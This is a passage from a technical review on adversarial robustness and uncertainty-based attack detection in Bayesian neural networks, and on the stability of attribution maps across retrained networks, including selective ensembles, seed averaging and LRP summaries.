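Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack called ZOO, which needs no gradient from the network. It estimates the slope of the loss by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. ZOO was also much less effective against Bayesian networks than against ordinary ones, which is useful evidence because ZOO has worked against networks whose gradients are hidden. But if rounding makes the probabilities exactly 1 and 0, small changes to the input may not change the computed loss either, and ZOO's estimated slope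 would then be zero. To settle whether these networks are more robust at ε = 0.1, someone would have to attack them with the corrected loss and rescaled scores.

The belief that Bayesian networks resist adversarial attacks has persisted even though the evidence for it has not held up. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the re-evaluation by Feng and colleagues in 2024, but in March 2025 a table by Sheinkman and Wade still listed Bayesian networks as "less sensitive" to such attacks than classical ones. Sheinkman and Wade's own experiments examined network size, unfamiliar inputs and ways of combining models.

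### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

A Bayesian average could still be useful if it were unusually uncertain about altered inputs, because the system could then reject them. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected the images whose averaged probabilities were most spread out, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged the result over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores about 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

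They also designed a two-stage attack, PGD+. It spends 40 steps making the label wrong, then 40 more lowering the uncertainty, without exceeding ε. The scores on MNIST were:

| Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

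Ordinary PGD defeats most of these detectors even though it does not target uncertainty. With two classes, uncertainty is highest when the correct label has probability 0.5. PGD keeps raising the loss beyond that point, until the network is confidently wrong. FGSM often stops near the boundary, where the network is still uncertain. HMC on MNIST is a partial exception, since it stayed above random rejection even under PGD+, but on Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.3% under the same attack.

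Smith and Gal had reported in 2018 that a dropout network could detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that Smith and Gal's code also applied softmax twice. It left the normalisation layers in training mode, so the statistics of each batch could reveal which group an image came from. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255, which destroyed most of their content. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

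Attackers can also disguise inputs that are unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing and altered only the clothing, to lower the network's uncertainty about it. The detectors then rejected the digits before the clothing. The score for HMC fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, and the scores for the other three methods fell to between 15% and 20%.

### How to attack an averaged prediction

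For networks with probabilities p₁, …, p_n for the correct label, the loss to raise is −log p̄, where p̄ is their mean. Its gradient is

−(∇p₁ + … + ∇p_n)/(p₁ + … + p_n).

The code should add the probabilities before differentiating the logarithm of the total. Averaging the separate gradients −∇pᵢ/pᵢ instead divides each network's ∇pᵢ by its own probability pᵢ. Per unit of change in probability, a network that already gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 then gets about 100 times the weight of one that is still nearly certain of that label. The same formula applies to deep ensembles.

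If the system always uses the same n networks, the formula is exact. If it draws new ones for each prediction, the attacker has to estimate both sums from a sample, and the ratio of the two estimates is slightly biased. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) removes this bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes. Its attacks can push any averaged quantity towards a chosen target, including a numerical prediction or the whole predictive distribution. For example, to move a mean prediction μ towards a target G, the attacker lowers (μ − G)², whose gradient is 2(μ − G)∇μ. The attacker should estimate μ − G and ∇μ from independent samples, because shared errors would bias the product. For a basic test of a classifier, the simple formula is probably enough, since Feng and colleagues broke every network they tested with ten samples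 per step.

The following checklist combines their recommendations with checks suggested by the results above:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Check whether the model outputs scores or probabilities, and make sure that softmax is applied only once.
3. Put normalisation layers in evaluation mode, but leave dropout and other sources of randomness on if the deployed system uses them.
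4. Record the size of the gradient at every step. If many entries are exactly zero, rescale the scores for the attack and test the finished images on the original model.
5. Compare the attack with random noise of the same size. If the noise does more damage, the attack is faulty.
6. Increase ε until the model fails. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so on ten equally common classes no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10%. A higher measured figure means that the attack is too weak.
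7. Attack one fixed network, or a few fixed samples, and test the resulting images on the full average.
8. If PGD still fails, use a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack.
9. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, attack the uncertainty as well as the label.
10. Run the same attacks on an ordinary network with the same architecture, at several radii and with several seeds.

Passing these tests is only evidence that known attacks fail. A guarantee requires a proof, such as the one for averaging over Gaussian noise in the inputs.

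### Training against attacks explicitly

If the posterior does not provide robustness by itself, training can add it. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) changed the likelihood to account for attacks and reported the first non-trivial robustness certificates for Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in its attack code too. They estimate that an HMC network's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 would be about 6% instead of 40%. That estimate concerns the measured attacks, so it does not refute the certificates. They also object that such methods change the training objective so that it no longer validly approximates any posterior.

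*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) addresses that objection by including the attacker in the model. It represents the attacker as a probability distribution over altered inputs x′, given the original x. The likelihood of a training label is then the average of p(y|x′, w) over that distribution, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the weights w that accounts for attacks. Training uses variational inference with an approximate objective. Prediction takes no longer than for an ordinary Bayesian neural network.

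They tested several versions on MNIST with attacks of L2 length up to 2. One version trained on a mixture of known attacks, and another on attacks generated by a second network. A third approach, purification, leaves the trained network unchanged. It weights every training image by how likely the attacker would be to turn it into the observed input, then averages the predictions for those images. The accuracies, in percent, were:

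| Model | Clean images | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network without a defence | 96 | 6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 14 |
| Trained on attacks from a second network | 96 | 60 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Purification | 89 | 81 |

Results for the undefended network confirm the main finding of Feng and colleagues under a different distance measure. The gain over standard adversarial training is harder to judge, because that baseline was trained on one-step attacks and would be stronger if trained on multi-step ones. The attacks are also much smaller than the earlier ones on MNIST, where changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4. Purification has the highest robust accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy and needs the whole training set at prediction time. The mixture included PGD, so its 70% was partly measured against an attack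 used in training. The version trained on attacks from a second network assumed no particular attack and still reached 60%.

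## Getting retrained networks to give the same explanation

Retraining a network can change the reasons for a decision even when the decision stays the same. A lender that updates its credit model might reject the same applicant twice, first because of low income and then because of existing debts. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson proved that two classifiers can agree on every label but have completely different gradients, then measured how much real networks differ.

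### Same labels, unrelated gradients

The theorem concerns a classifier that labels each input +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score h(x). For any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function g, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. Its score has the same gradient as g everywhere outside a strip along the decision boundary, and the strip can be as thin as we like.

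The proof builds the new score from g:

1. Divide the input space into connected regions where the first classifier gives a single label.
2. In each region labelled +1, subtract the lowest value of g and add a positive constant c, so that the score is always positive.
3. In each region labelled −1, subtract the highest value of g and then subtract c, so that the score is always negative.
4. Within a distance ε/2 of the boundary, multiply the score by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. This brings the score smoothly to zero at the boundary.

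Steps 2 and 3 only shift g by a constant within each region, so they leave its gradient unchanged.

Suppose the label is the sign of x₁, g is sin(x₂) and c is 0.1. The new score is sin(x₂) + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 1.1 where x₁ is negative. Its gradient outside the strip is (0, cos x₂), so an attribution map attributes the score entirely to x₂, even though the label depends only on x₁.

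Such a classifier can have a low training loss even though the construction preserves only labels, not scores, because c can be any positive number. With c = 10, every correctly labelled example outside the strip has a loss below 0.00005. A low loss therefore can't guarantee sensible gradients, and only experiments can show how much trained networks differ.

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets. On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, the input gradients of two networks with different seeds shared on average 27% of their top five features for the same applicant. This was only slightly more than the 20% overlap between a single network's gradients for two random applicants. When the networks differed by one training example instead of the seed, the overlap for the same applicant was 49%.

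Retrained networks disagree on German Credit partly because it is small and hard to predict, but they can also disagree when their predictions are accurate. On a dataset of brain recordings from people with and without seizures, the networks were 97.5% accurate but shared only 12% of their top five features. On the other three tabular datasets, they shared 67% to 83%.

### A vote that can abstain

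The remedy that Black and colleagues propose for unstable labels is a selective ensemble:

1. Train n networks with independent random seeds.
2. For a new input, count the votes for each label. Call the leading label A and the runner-up B.
3. Compute the probability p that a fair coin, tossed once for each vote for A or B, would split at least as unevenly as the votes did.
4. If p is at most α, return A. Otherwise abstain.

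With ten networks and α = 0.05, the ensemble answers on a 9–1 vote, because ten fair coin flips split at least that unevenly in only 22 of 1,024 cases (p = 0.02). It abstains on an 8–2 vote, because 112 of the 1,024 cases are at least that uneven (p = 0.11). Five networks can never give an answer at this level, since even a unanimous vote has p = 0.06. If only two labels receive votes, fifteen networks need at least 12 votes for the leading label, and twenty need at least 15.

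For any input, an ensemble has a probability of at most α of returning a label other than the one this training recipe produces most often. That most frequent label may still be wrong. If the ensembles abstain on at most a fraction β of inputs on average, two of them differ on at most 2(α + β) of inputs, counting an abstention by either as a difference. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, this limit is 16%.

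These are the percentages of test inputs affected when only the seed varies:

| Dataset | Some of 24 single networks disagree | Some of 24 plain ensembles of 20 disagree | Selective ensemble of 10 abstains | Selective ensemble of 20 abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Adult (income) | 8.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Seizure | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
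| Warfarin (drug dose) | 9.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

No two selective ensembles returned conflicting labels. This is plausible even for difficult inputs, because if 60% of all networks predict A, a selective ensemble of ten has only a 0.2% probability of returning B. But some of the instability remains as differences in whether ensembles abstain. If 85% of networks give an applicant the same label, then about half the time one of two ensembles will answer and the other will abstain. With 20 networks, the selective ensemble abstains on about as many inputs as plain ensembles disagree on, so its main benefit is to identify the borderline cases.

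Abstentions can affect some groups more than others. With 20 networks, the abstention rate on German Credit was 20.5% for younger applicants and 13.0% for older ones, so a lender would need to check which applicants get no answer.

Black and colleagues explain an ensemble's decision by averaging its networks' gradients for the majority label. This roughly doubled the agreement between explanations, on average, on their main measures. Agreement was even higher for selective ensembles on German Credit, but partly because the comparison left out applicants on whom they abstained. The averaged gradients explain the networks' mean score, which can be highest for a label other than the majority one.

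### Averaging maps over many initialisations

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) treat the variation caused by the random seed as noise to average out. They want to learn about the data rather than about any one network.

They trained 30 networks of the same architecture from different random weights, computed a map of the same image from each, and took the mean and standard deviation at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the mean map divided by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the seed contributes more to a single map than everything the networks have in common. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ratios were:

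| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution when features are added in different orders, LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. Adding input noise to integrated gradients barely changed the ratio, which fits the earlier argument that Gaussian averaging does little to reduce differences between networks trained from different seeds.

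A ratio of s corresponds to a cosine similarity of about s²/(1 + s²) between two networks' maps, so a ratio of 0.59 means a cosine of about 0.26. Averaging n independent networks multiplies the ratio by √n. Averaging 30 networks therefore raises a ratio of 0.59 to 3.2, and the expected cosine between two such averages is 0.91. Using the same rule, Woerl and colleagues estimate that averaging multiplies the ratio by 5.5 for 30 networks and by 7 for 50, which they say raises every ratio well above 1.

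That is probably too optimistic for the noisiest maps. The mean of 30 maps with nothing in common would not be exactly zero, so the measured ratio would still be about 1/√30 = 0.18. The lowest ratio in the experiments, 0.25 for SHAP on a VGG network, therefore corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.17. Averaging 30 networks would raise the true ratio to just under 1.

Grad-CAM's high ratios also warrant some caution because its maps have no negative values, and such maps always have something in common. Even unrelated maps with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7. Last-layer Grad-CAM looked more stable to the eye, but Woerl and colleagues still found pairs of networks whose maps could lead to different interpretations.

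To find the source of the noise, they trained many small network designs on Fashion-MNIST, 20 times each. Wider layers raised the ratio, extra depth lowered it, and adding ReLU units or max-pooling lowered it sharply. In a separate test with ResNets, giving every network the same initial weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. The random order of the training data therefore also causes much of the variation, so fixing the initial weights can't replace averaging.

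Averaging maps this way takes 30 to 50 complete training runs, and each explanation needs a map from every network. One desktop computer was enough for these small image networks, but the method is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train. Rerunning the explanation method on one network takes much less computation, but it doesn't address the variation between retrained networks. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the importance scores varied far less with the explainer's seed than with the model's seed.

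Fewer networks may be enough to answer coarser questions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how strongly different models rely on each region of an image, and the correlations between these regional scores stayed stable across training seeds. This fits the earlier result for delivery routes, where broad families of features were much more stable than individual stops.

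### What the mean direction describes

If the average map becomes stable, we still have to work out what it describes. In *Great Minds Think Alike*, Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024) trained 100 networks at each of five widths. They did this for shallow and deep versions of both plain convolutional networks and ResNets, on three image datasets. They scaled every input gradient to length 1, so only its direction counted.

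Two wide networks had more similar gradients than two narrow ones. A narrow network's gradients were also more similar to a wide network's than to another narrow network's. This happens if the gradients of networks of all widths scatter around the same mean direction and those of wide networks scatter less. For example, if the cosine between gradients is 0.04 for two narrow networks and 0.16 for two wide ones, it should be √(0.04 × 0.16) = 0.08 for a narrow and a wide network.

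Wang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the mean directions. Within one architecture, these were nearly identical across widths and depths, with cosines close to 1. Single networks were far less alike, with an average cosine of 0.075 between two networks in one set that varied both initial weights and data order. At that value, the cosine formula gives a cosine of 0.89 between two averages of 100 networks, but only 0.27 between one network and the mean. Each network's gradient is then about 74 degrees from the mean, so the mean explains very little about why any one network made its decision.

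The shared direction affects how individual networks behave. Wang and colleagues altered images using the mean gradient and tested them on networks whose gradients they had not used. These images lowered the networks' scores more than images altered with a single other network's gradient. The cosines may explain the difference, since they imply that a small change along the mean gradient changes a network's score at about 27% of the maximum rate, compared with 7.5% for another network's gradient.

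It is less clear whether the direction comes from the data or the architecture. In their experiments on mean directions, Wang and colleagues call it an intrinsic property of the architecture, but in their conclusion they suggest it has more to do with the dataset. Both seem to matter. Untrained networks had cosines near zero, so the architecture alone doesn't produce a shared direction. But the close match held within each architecture, which suggests the architecture affects what networks learn from the same images.

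Like any average over seeds, the mean also keeps accidental patterns from the training examples the networks share. A better test would be to train groups of networks on separate halves of the data, with several architectures, and compare the mean directions. Agreement across data halves and architectures would be much stronger evidence of a pattern in the world.

The explanation also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) combined the top-ranked words from ten text models fine-tuned with different seeds. The explanation methods still differed in which kinds of words and positions they favoured, and averaging over more seeds cannot correct that.

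### When two features are interchangeable

Some disagreement remains because no single ranking of features is right for every model. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, and half of the equally accurate models rely on one and half on the other. A ranking that accurately reflects each model must then change after some retrainings. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

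The proposed remedy averages SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and gives up completeness by reporting a tie when the difference between two features is not statistically significant. If the gap between two features' scores has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, averaging about 2.71σ²/Δ² models gives a 95% chance of ranking the two features correctly. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ, but 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ.

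*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends using 25 models to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. By the same calculation, 25 are enough only if Δ is at least 0.47σ. Pairs with a smaller Δ need more models or should be reported as tied. Reporting a tie is also more honest to the applicant than giving an order that depends on the seed. Most of the paper's evidence comes from boosted decision trees, but the argument about interchangeable features applies equally to neural networks.

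### Averaging with fewer training runs

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* gets more variety out of each trained network. One method adds Gaussian noise to the weights of one layer many times and averages the resulting networks. Another connects pairs of networks by a curve through weight space,

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of trained weights. The user trains the bend point θ so that the loss stays low along the whole curve, then averages networks from different values of t. A curve can go around the loss barrier that usually lies on the straight line between two networks.

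The experiments used 1,000 small networks for each of five financial datasets. Combining Gaussian averaging with Bayesian model averaging improved the agreement between top features by up to five times as much as plain ensembling with the same number of trained networks. The effect of the weight noise depended heavily on which layer received it. The networks were trained without weight decay or dropout to make their explanations vary widely, so the gains may be smaller for networks trained in the usual way.

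Averaging weights during training needs only one run. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, update a running average of the weights after every batch. At the end of each pass through the data, they replace the network's weights with this average and continue training. Unlike ordinary stochastic weight averaging, this changes the path of training. A second version updates the average only after unusually large steps.

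Both versions were tested on small text classifiers with ten seeds each. Under ordinary training, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The methods reduced the spread in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average. In one example, the difference between the networks' attention weights, which measure how much the network uses each word, fell by about 60%. Explanations from gradients and LIME also became more consistent.

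Retrained networks can have a smaller spread in accuracy and still give different labels. The attention measure, relative entropy, also falls if every network spreads its attention more evenly, even if the networks don't find the same important words. The overlap between the top 20% of words is less affected by this, and it improved too. Greater stability can come with lower accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, the standard deviation of the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 2.26 to 0.25 points, but its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

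Madhyastha and Jain think the repeated averaging keeps training on a more cautious path, which may explain why separate runs end up more alike. Each run still produces one network from one seed, so a user needs a second run to measure how much variation between seeds remains.

### Keeping explanations when the data change

Lenders usually retrain because they have new data. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied when an explanation given before the update still holds afterwards. Their first result limits how far the weights can move when a trained network continues training on a slightly different dataset:

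change in weights ≤ √(Ld/γ) + C.

Here d measures how different the datasets are when each old example is matched to a new one to minimize the total distance. L measures how sensitive the old network is to its input, γ is the strength of weight decay, and C is a small constant. A second result limits the change in the input gradient to a multiple of the change in weights. For a network with one hidden layer, this multiple grows with the size of the weights and with how sharply the activation function bends.

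The theory therefore favours strong weight decay and smooth activation functions. It assumes that training always reaches a unique best solution, which is unrealistic for deep networks, so Meyer and colleagues use it only to predict which settings should help. They tested the predictions on five-layer networks that classify countries by life expectancy, first trained on data from before 2012 and then updated with the full dataset. The average change in the input gradient was:

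| Activation and weight decay | Continued training | Retrained from the same initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, none | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus (β = 5), 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Part of the improvement from weight decay may come from shorter gradients, but with strong weight decay or softplus, the top five features and their signs also matched more often across retrained networks. A lower learning rate, larger batches and fewer passes through the data helped as well.

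SmoothGrad made the largest difference among the explanation methods. On a home-loan dataset with slightly noisy training inputs, plain gradients gave the same top five features with the same signs for the old and new networks for 1% of applicants, while SmoothGrad did so for 90%. SmoothGrad's results across seeds were weak. It probably did better here because Meyer and colleagues reused the same initial weights for every retraining, so the old and new networks were already similar and differed mostly in small fluctuations that averaging over input noise can remove.

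They recommend continuing training from the old weights where possible, with softplus units and as much weight decay as accuracy allows. An applicant who follows a lender's advice from last year is then more likely to benefit from it this year. But continued training preserves whatever reasons the first seed happened to produce. To find out whether those reasons reflect the data, the lender still has to train networks from different seeds and compare them.

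## Explaining a Bayesian network by averaging over its samples

A Bayesian neural network has many explanations for each prediction, because every network drawn from the posterior has its own attribution map. The mean of these maps is the simplest summary, but it doesn't show how much they differ. Bykov and colleagues therefore study the whole distribution of maps.

### From many maps to one picture

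The procedure works with any explanation method and any way of sampling networks:

1. Draw N networks from the posterior or an approximation to it. Bykov and colleagues usually draw 100.
2. Compute a map of the same input, for the same class, from each network.
3. Summarise the N values at each pixel, or sort the whole maps into groups.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) proposed using Monte Carlo dropout to supply the samples, so a network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining.

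Besides the mean, there are three pixel-by-pixel summaries. The intersection map shows the 5th percentile at each pixel, so a pixel is positive only if about 95% of the networks gave it positive relevance. The union map shows the 95th percentile, which is positive if more than about 5% of the networks did. A third map, UAI+, shows how many networks gave the pixel clearly positive relevance. To compute it, divide all the maps by the largest value found in any of them, then count the networks whose value exceeds 0.05. (The paper's formula gives the share below the threshold, but its pictures use red for pixels that most networks found important.)

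Here are four pixels as 100 networks might score them:

| Relevance in the 100 networks | Mean | Intersection | Union | Share above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in all of them | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.8 in 50, 0 in 50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.8 in 75, −0.8 in 25 | 0.40 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.8 in 3, 0 in 97 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The first three pixels look the same in the mean map, although only one of them is similarly important across the networks. The last pixel is very important in three networks, but even the union map doesn't show it.

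Percentile maps may not resemble the map of any one network. If half the networks rely on a cat's left eye and half on its right, the union map shows both eyes and the intersection map shows neither. An intersection map can therefore be blank even when every network relies on some feature. For one photograph of a cat in the paper, the intersection map showed only the eyes and nose, while the union map also showed the whiskers.

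### Seven groups of maps for one pair of trousers

Bykov and colleagues trained a small image network with dropout on Fashion-MNIST and computed many input gradients for one picture of trousers. The gradient maps fell into seven groups with visibly different average patterns.

Averaging all the maps blends these patterns. If one group of networks responds to the outer edges of the legs and another to the gap between them, the mean map highlights both, which suggests a strategy that neither group uses. Showing a separate average map for each group, along with its share of the networks, avoids this problem.

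To find the groups, Bykov and colleagues first rescale the maps and shrink them so that small shifts matter less. They then link each map to its nearest neighbours and look for sets of maps with many links inside and few to the outside. A matrix built from the links has one eigenvalue close to zero for each set, and the next eigenvalue is clearly larger, so the eigenvalues indicate how many sets there are. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a set.

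The groups may not match separate regions of the posterior. All the trousers maps came from one training run, and each sample switched off about half of the network's filters. A network of this type usually has only six filters in its first layer, so the groups may partly reflect which of those filters were off. Clustering algorithms can also divide a continuous spread of maps into groups. A useful check is to draw a second batch of networks and see whether the same groups appear in similar proportions.

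### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of these experiments use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score of one class and passes it back through the network until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a unit's relevance is divided among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit j has activation aⱼ and its connection to unit k has weight wⱼₖ, its contribution to k is aⱼwⱼₖ, and its relevance under the epsilon rule is

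Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ)] Rₖ.

With ε = 0 this is LRP-0, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to bias terms. A small positive ε prevents division by zero and reduces noise in the map (*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

Two other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The gamma rule increases positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions altogether. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.9, which almost cancel:

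| Rule | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | −29 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.1 | 8.25 | −7.25 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the second contribution from −2.9 to −2.8 would halve the first input's relevance under LRP-0, from 30 to 15, but would have no effect under the alpha-beta rule. The choice of rule therefore affects stability even before averaging.

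### Do the summaries find the right pixels?

Bykov and colleagues tested the summaries on 10,000 images of digits pasted onto photographs, like those in the NoiseGrad tests. They used the epsilon rule and 100 samples per image. The first of two scores, AUC, is the chance that a random pixel in the digit's area gets more relevance than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the digit's area, which is 0.25 for a random map.

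| Map | AUC, deep ensemble | Share inside, deep ensemble | AUC, dropout | Share inside, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the mean weights | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the maps | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With dropout, the mean map was no better than the map of a single network with the mean weights, and the gains came from the percentiles. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map covers more of the digit and that the intersection map is more reliable where it is positive.

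A simpler explanation for the union map's high AUC may be that relevance fluctuates more on the digit than on the background. Suppose relevance varies around zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 on the digit and 0.1 on the background. The 95th percentile is then about 1.6 on the digit and 0.16 on the background, and the 5th percentile is about −1.6 and −0.16. The union map ranks the digit above the background and the intersection map ranks it below, even though the networks don't agree on the sign of any pixel's relevance. This fits the intersection map's AUC of 0.16, which is far below chance. If that map only left parts of the digit blank, its AUC would be closer to 0.5. As with VarGrad, the size of the fluctuations seems to locate the object better than the average relevance does.

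An intersection map can also end up with no positive relevance. With the Laplace approximation, the share of positive relevance inside the digit's area averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A share of 1 for 78% of the images and 0 for the rest would give these figures. The zeros would probably be maps with no positive relevance.

Bykov and colleagues compared the maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked on patches of lung tissue. The AUC was 0.65 for the network with mean weights, 0.66 for the mean map, 0.61 for the intersection map and 0.72 for the union map, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 across images. They suggest using the intersection map to decide where to look first and the union map for screening, where missing a tumour is the worse error. They have not tested either use with pathologists.

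A third experiment tested for reliance on watermarks, a known shortcut in some image networks. A photographer's watermark was prominent in the intersection map for "horse", and Chinese-language watermarks were prominent for "carton" and "monitor". This is good evidence that the shortcut does not depend on a few dropout masks. But all the samples came from one trained network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a retrained network would use the shortcut too.

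### Why averaged maps might resist attacks

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) extends the earlier argument about vanishing gradients from predictions to explanations. Under the same idealised assumptions, it proves that at any point x on the surface where the data lie, the off-surface part of the gradient ∇f(x, w) averages to zero over the posterior.

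An averaged map would therefore keep only directions in which real data vary. For a handwritten digit, brightening a corner pixel could greatly change each network's score, yet that pixel could still have no relevance in the averaged map.

The proof pairs networks with opposite slopes, as the 2020 argument did, and has the same gap. The Gaussian-process proof in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* closes that gap only for data on a flat surface.

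Extending the theorem from gradients to LRP requires another assumption. Carbone and colleagues approximate an LRP map by multiplying x − x* by the gradient at x*, where x* is a neutral image similar to x with a class score of zero. The theorem applies only if x* also lies on the data surface. But each network may have its own neutral image, and nothing guarantees that it looks like real data.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the map of the clean image. An attack usually moves the image off the surface, where the average slope can reappear, as in the earlier ReLU example. The map is stable only if the average gradient changes slowly near the surface, and the theorem doesn't limit how fast it changes.

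### Tests on 500 images

Carbone and colleagues measured stability by the top-k overlap between the maps before and after an attack. They ranked pixels by absolute relevance and expressed k as a percentage of all pixels. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes top-k overlap as a widely used score.

They attacked 500 test images from each dataset with FGSM and PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.2. They compared each Bayesian network with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, both of the same architecture. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used 10, 50 or 100 posterior samples from HMC or variational inference. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 samples from variational inference.

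The overlap was considerably higher for the Bayesian networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under all three LRP rules. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest. Carbone and colleagues think the theorem's conditions probably don't hold for CIFAR-10 because its images are more complex and the dataset is fairly small.

The paper details one MNIST example in which FGSM failed to change the label. With k = 30, the overlap was 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the average of 100 samples. About a third of the top pixels therefore differed between the two Bayesian maps, although the paper calls them "essentially identical".

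On MNIST, the overlap score mainly shows whether the digit's pixels still rank above background pixels that the attack has brightened. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical image are black, and the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules all multiply by the pixel's value. If black is stored as 0, black pixels get no relevance, so the top 20% of a clean map is roughly the digit itself. The overlap can therefore stay high even if the ranking within the digit changes completely.

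It is also unclear which quantity the scores represent. The text describes averaging the sampled networks' maps, but the formula averages the networks' separate overlap scores. Averaging the separate scores gives little information about whether the averaged map is stable.

### How strong were the attacks?

Carbone and colleagues, who presented their work in July 2022, attacked predictions by averaging the gradients of the individual losses. Feng and colleagues later showed that this is a weak way to attack an averaged prediction. They did not examine the code for the explanation tests, so it is not known whether that code also contains the other errors they found, such as applying softmax twice.

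If it does, explanations could look much more stable than they are. When an attack's gradient rounds to zero, the image doesn't change, so the overlap is 1 whether or not the explanation is stable.

Failed attacks could also explain another of the paper's findings. Carbone and colleagues compared top-k overlap with softmax robustness, which is 1 minus the largest change in any class probability. For Bayesian networks, the two were positively correlated, especially with more samples. The researchers conclude that the successful attacks changed the image in directions that matter to the task. But an attack that barely changes the image leaves both scores near 1, so a mix of successful and failed attacks would produce the same correlation.

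The result for ordinary networks is more certain. Their maps often changed a lot even when their probabilities hardly changed, which agrees with what Ghorbani and colleagues found.

### Attacks aimed at the map

Carbone and colleagues also attacked the explanations directly, using three methods:

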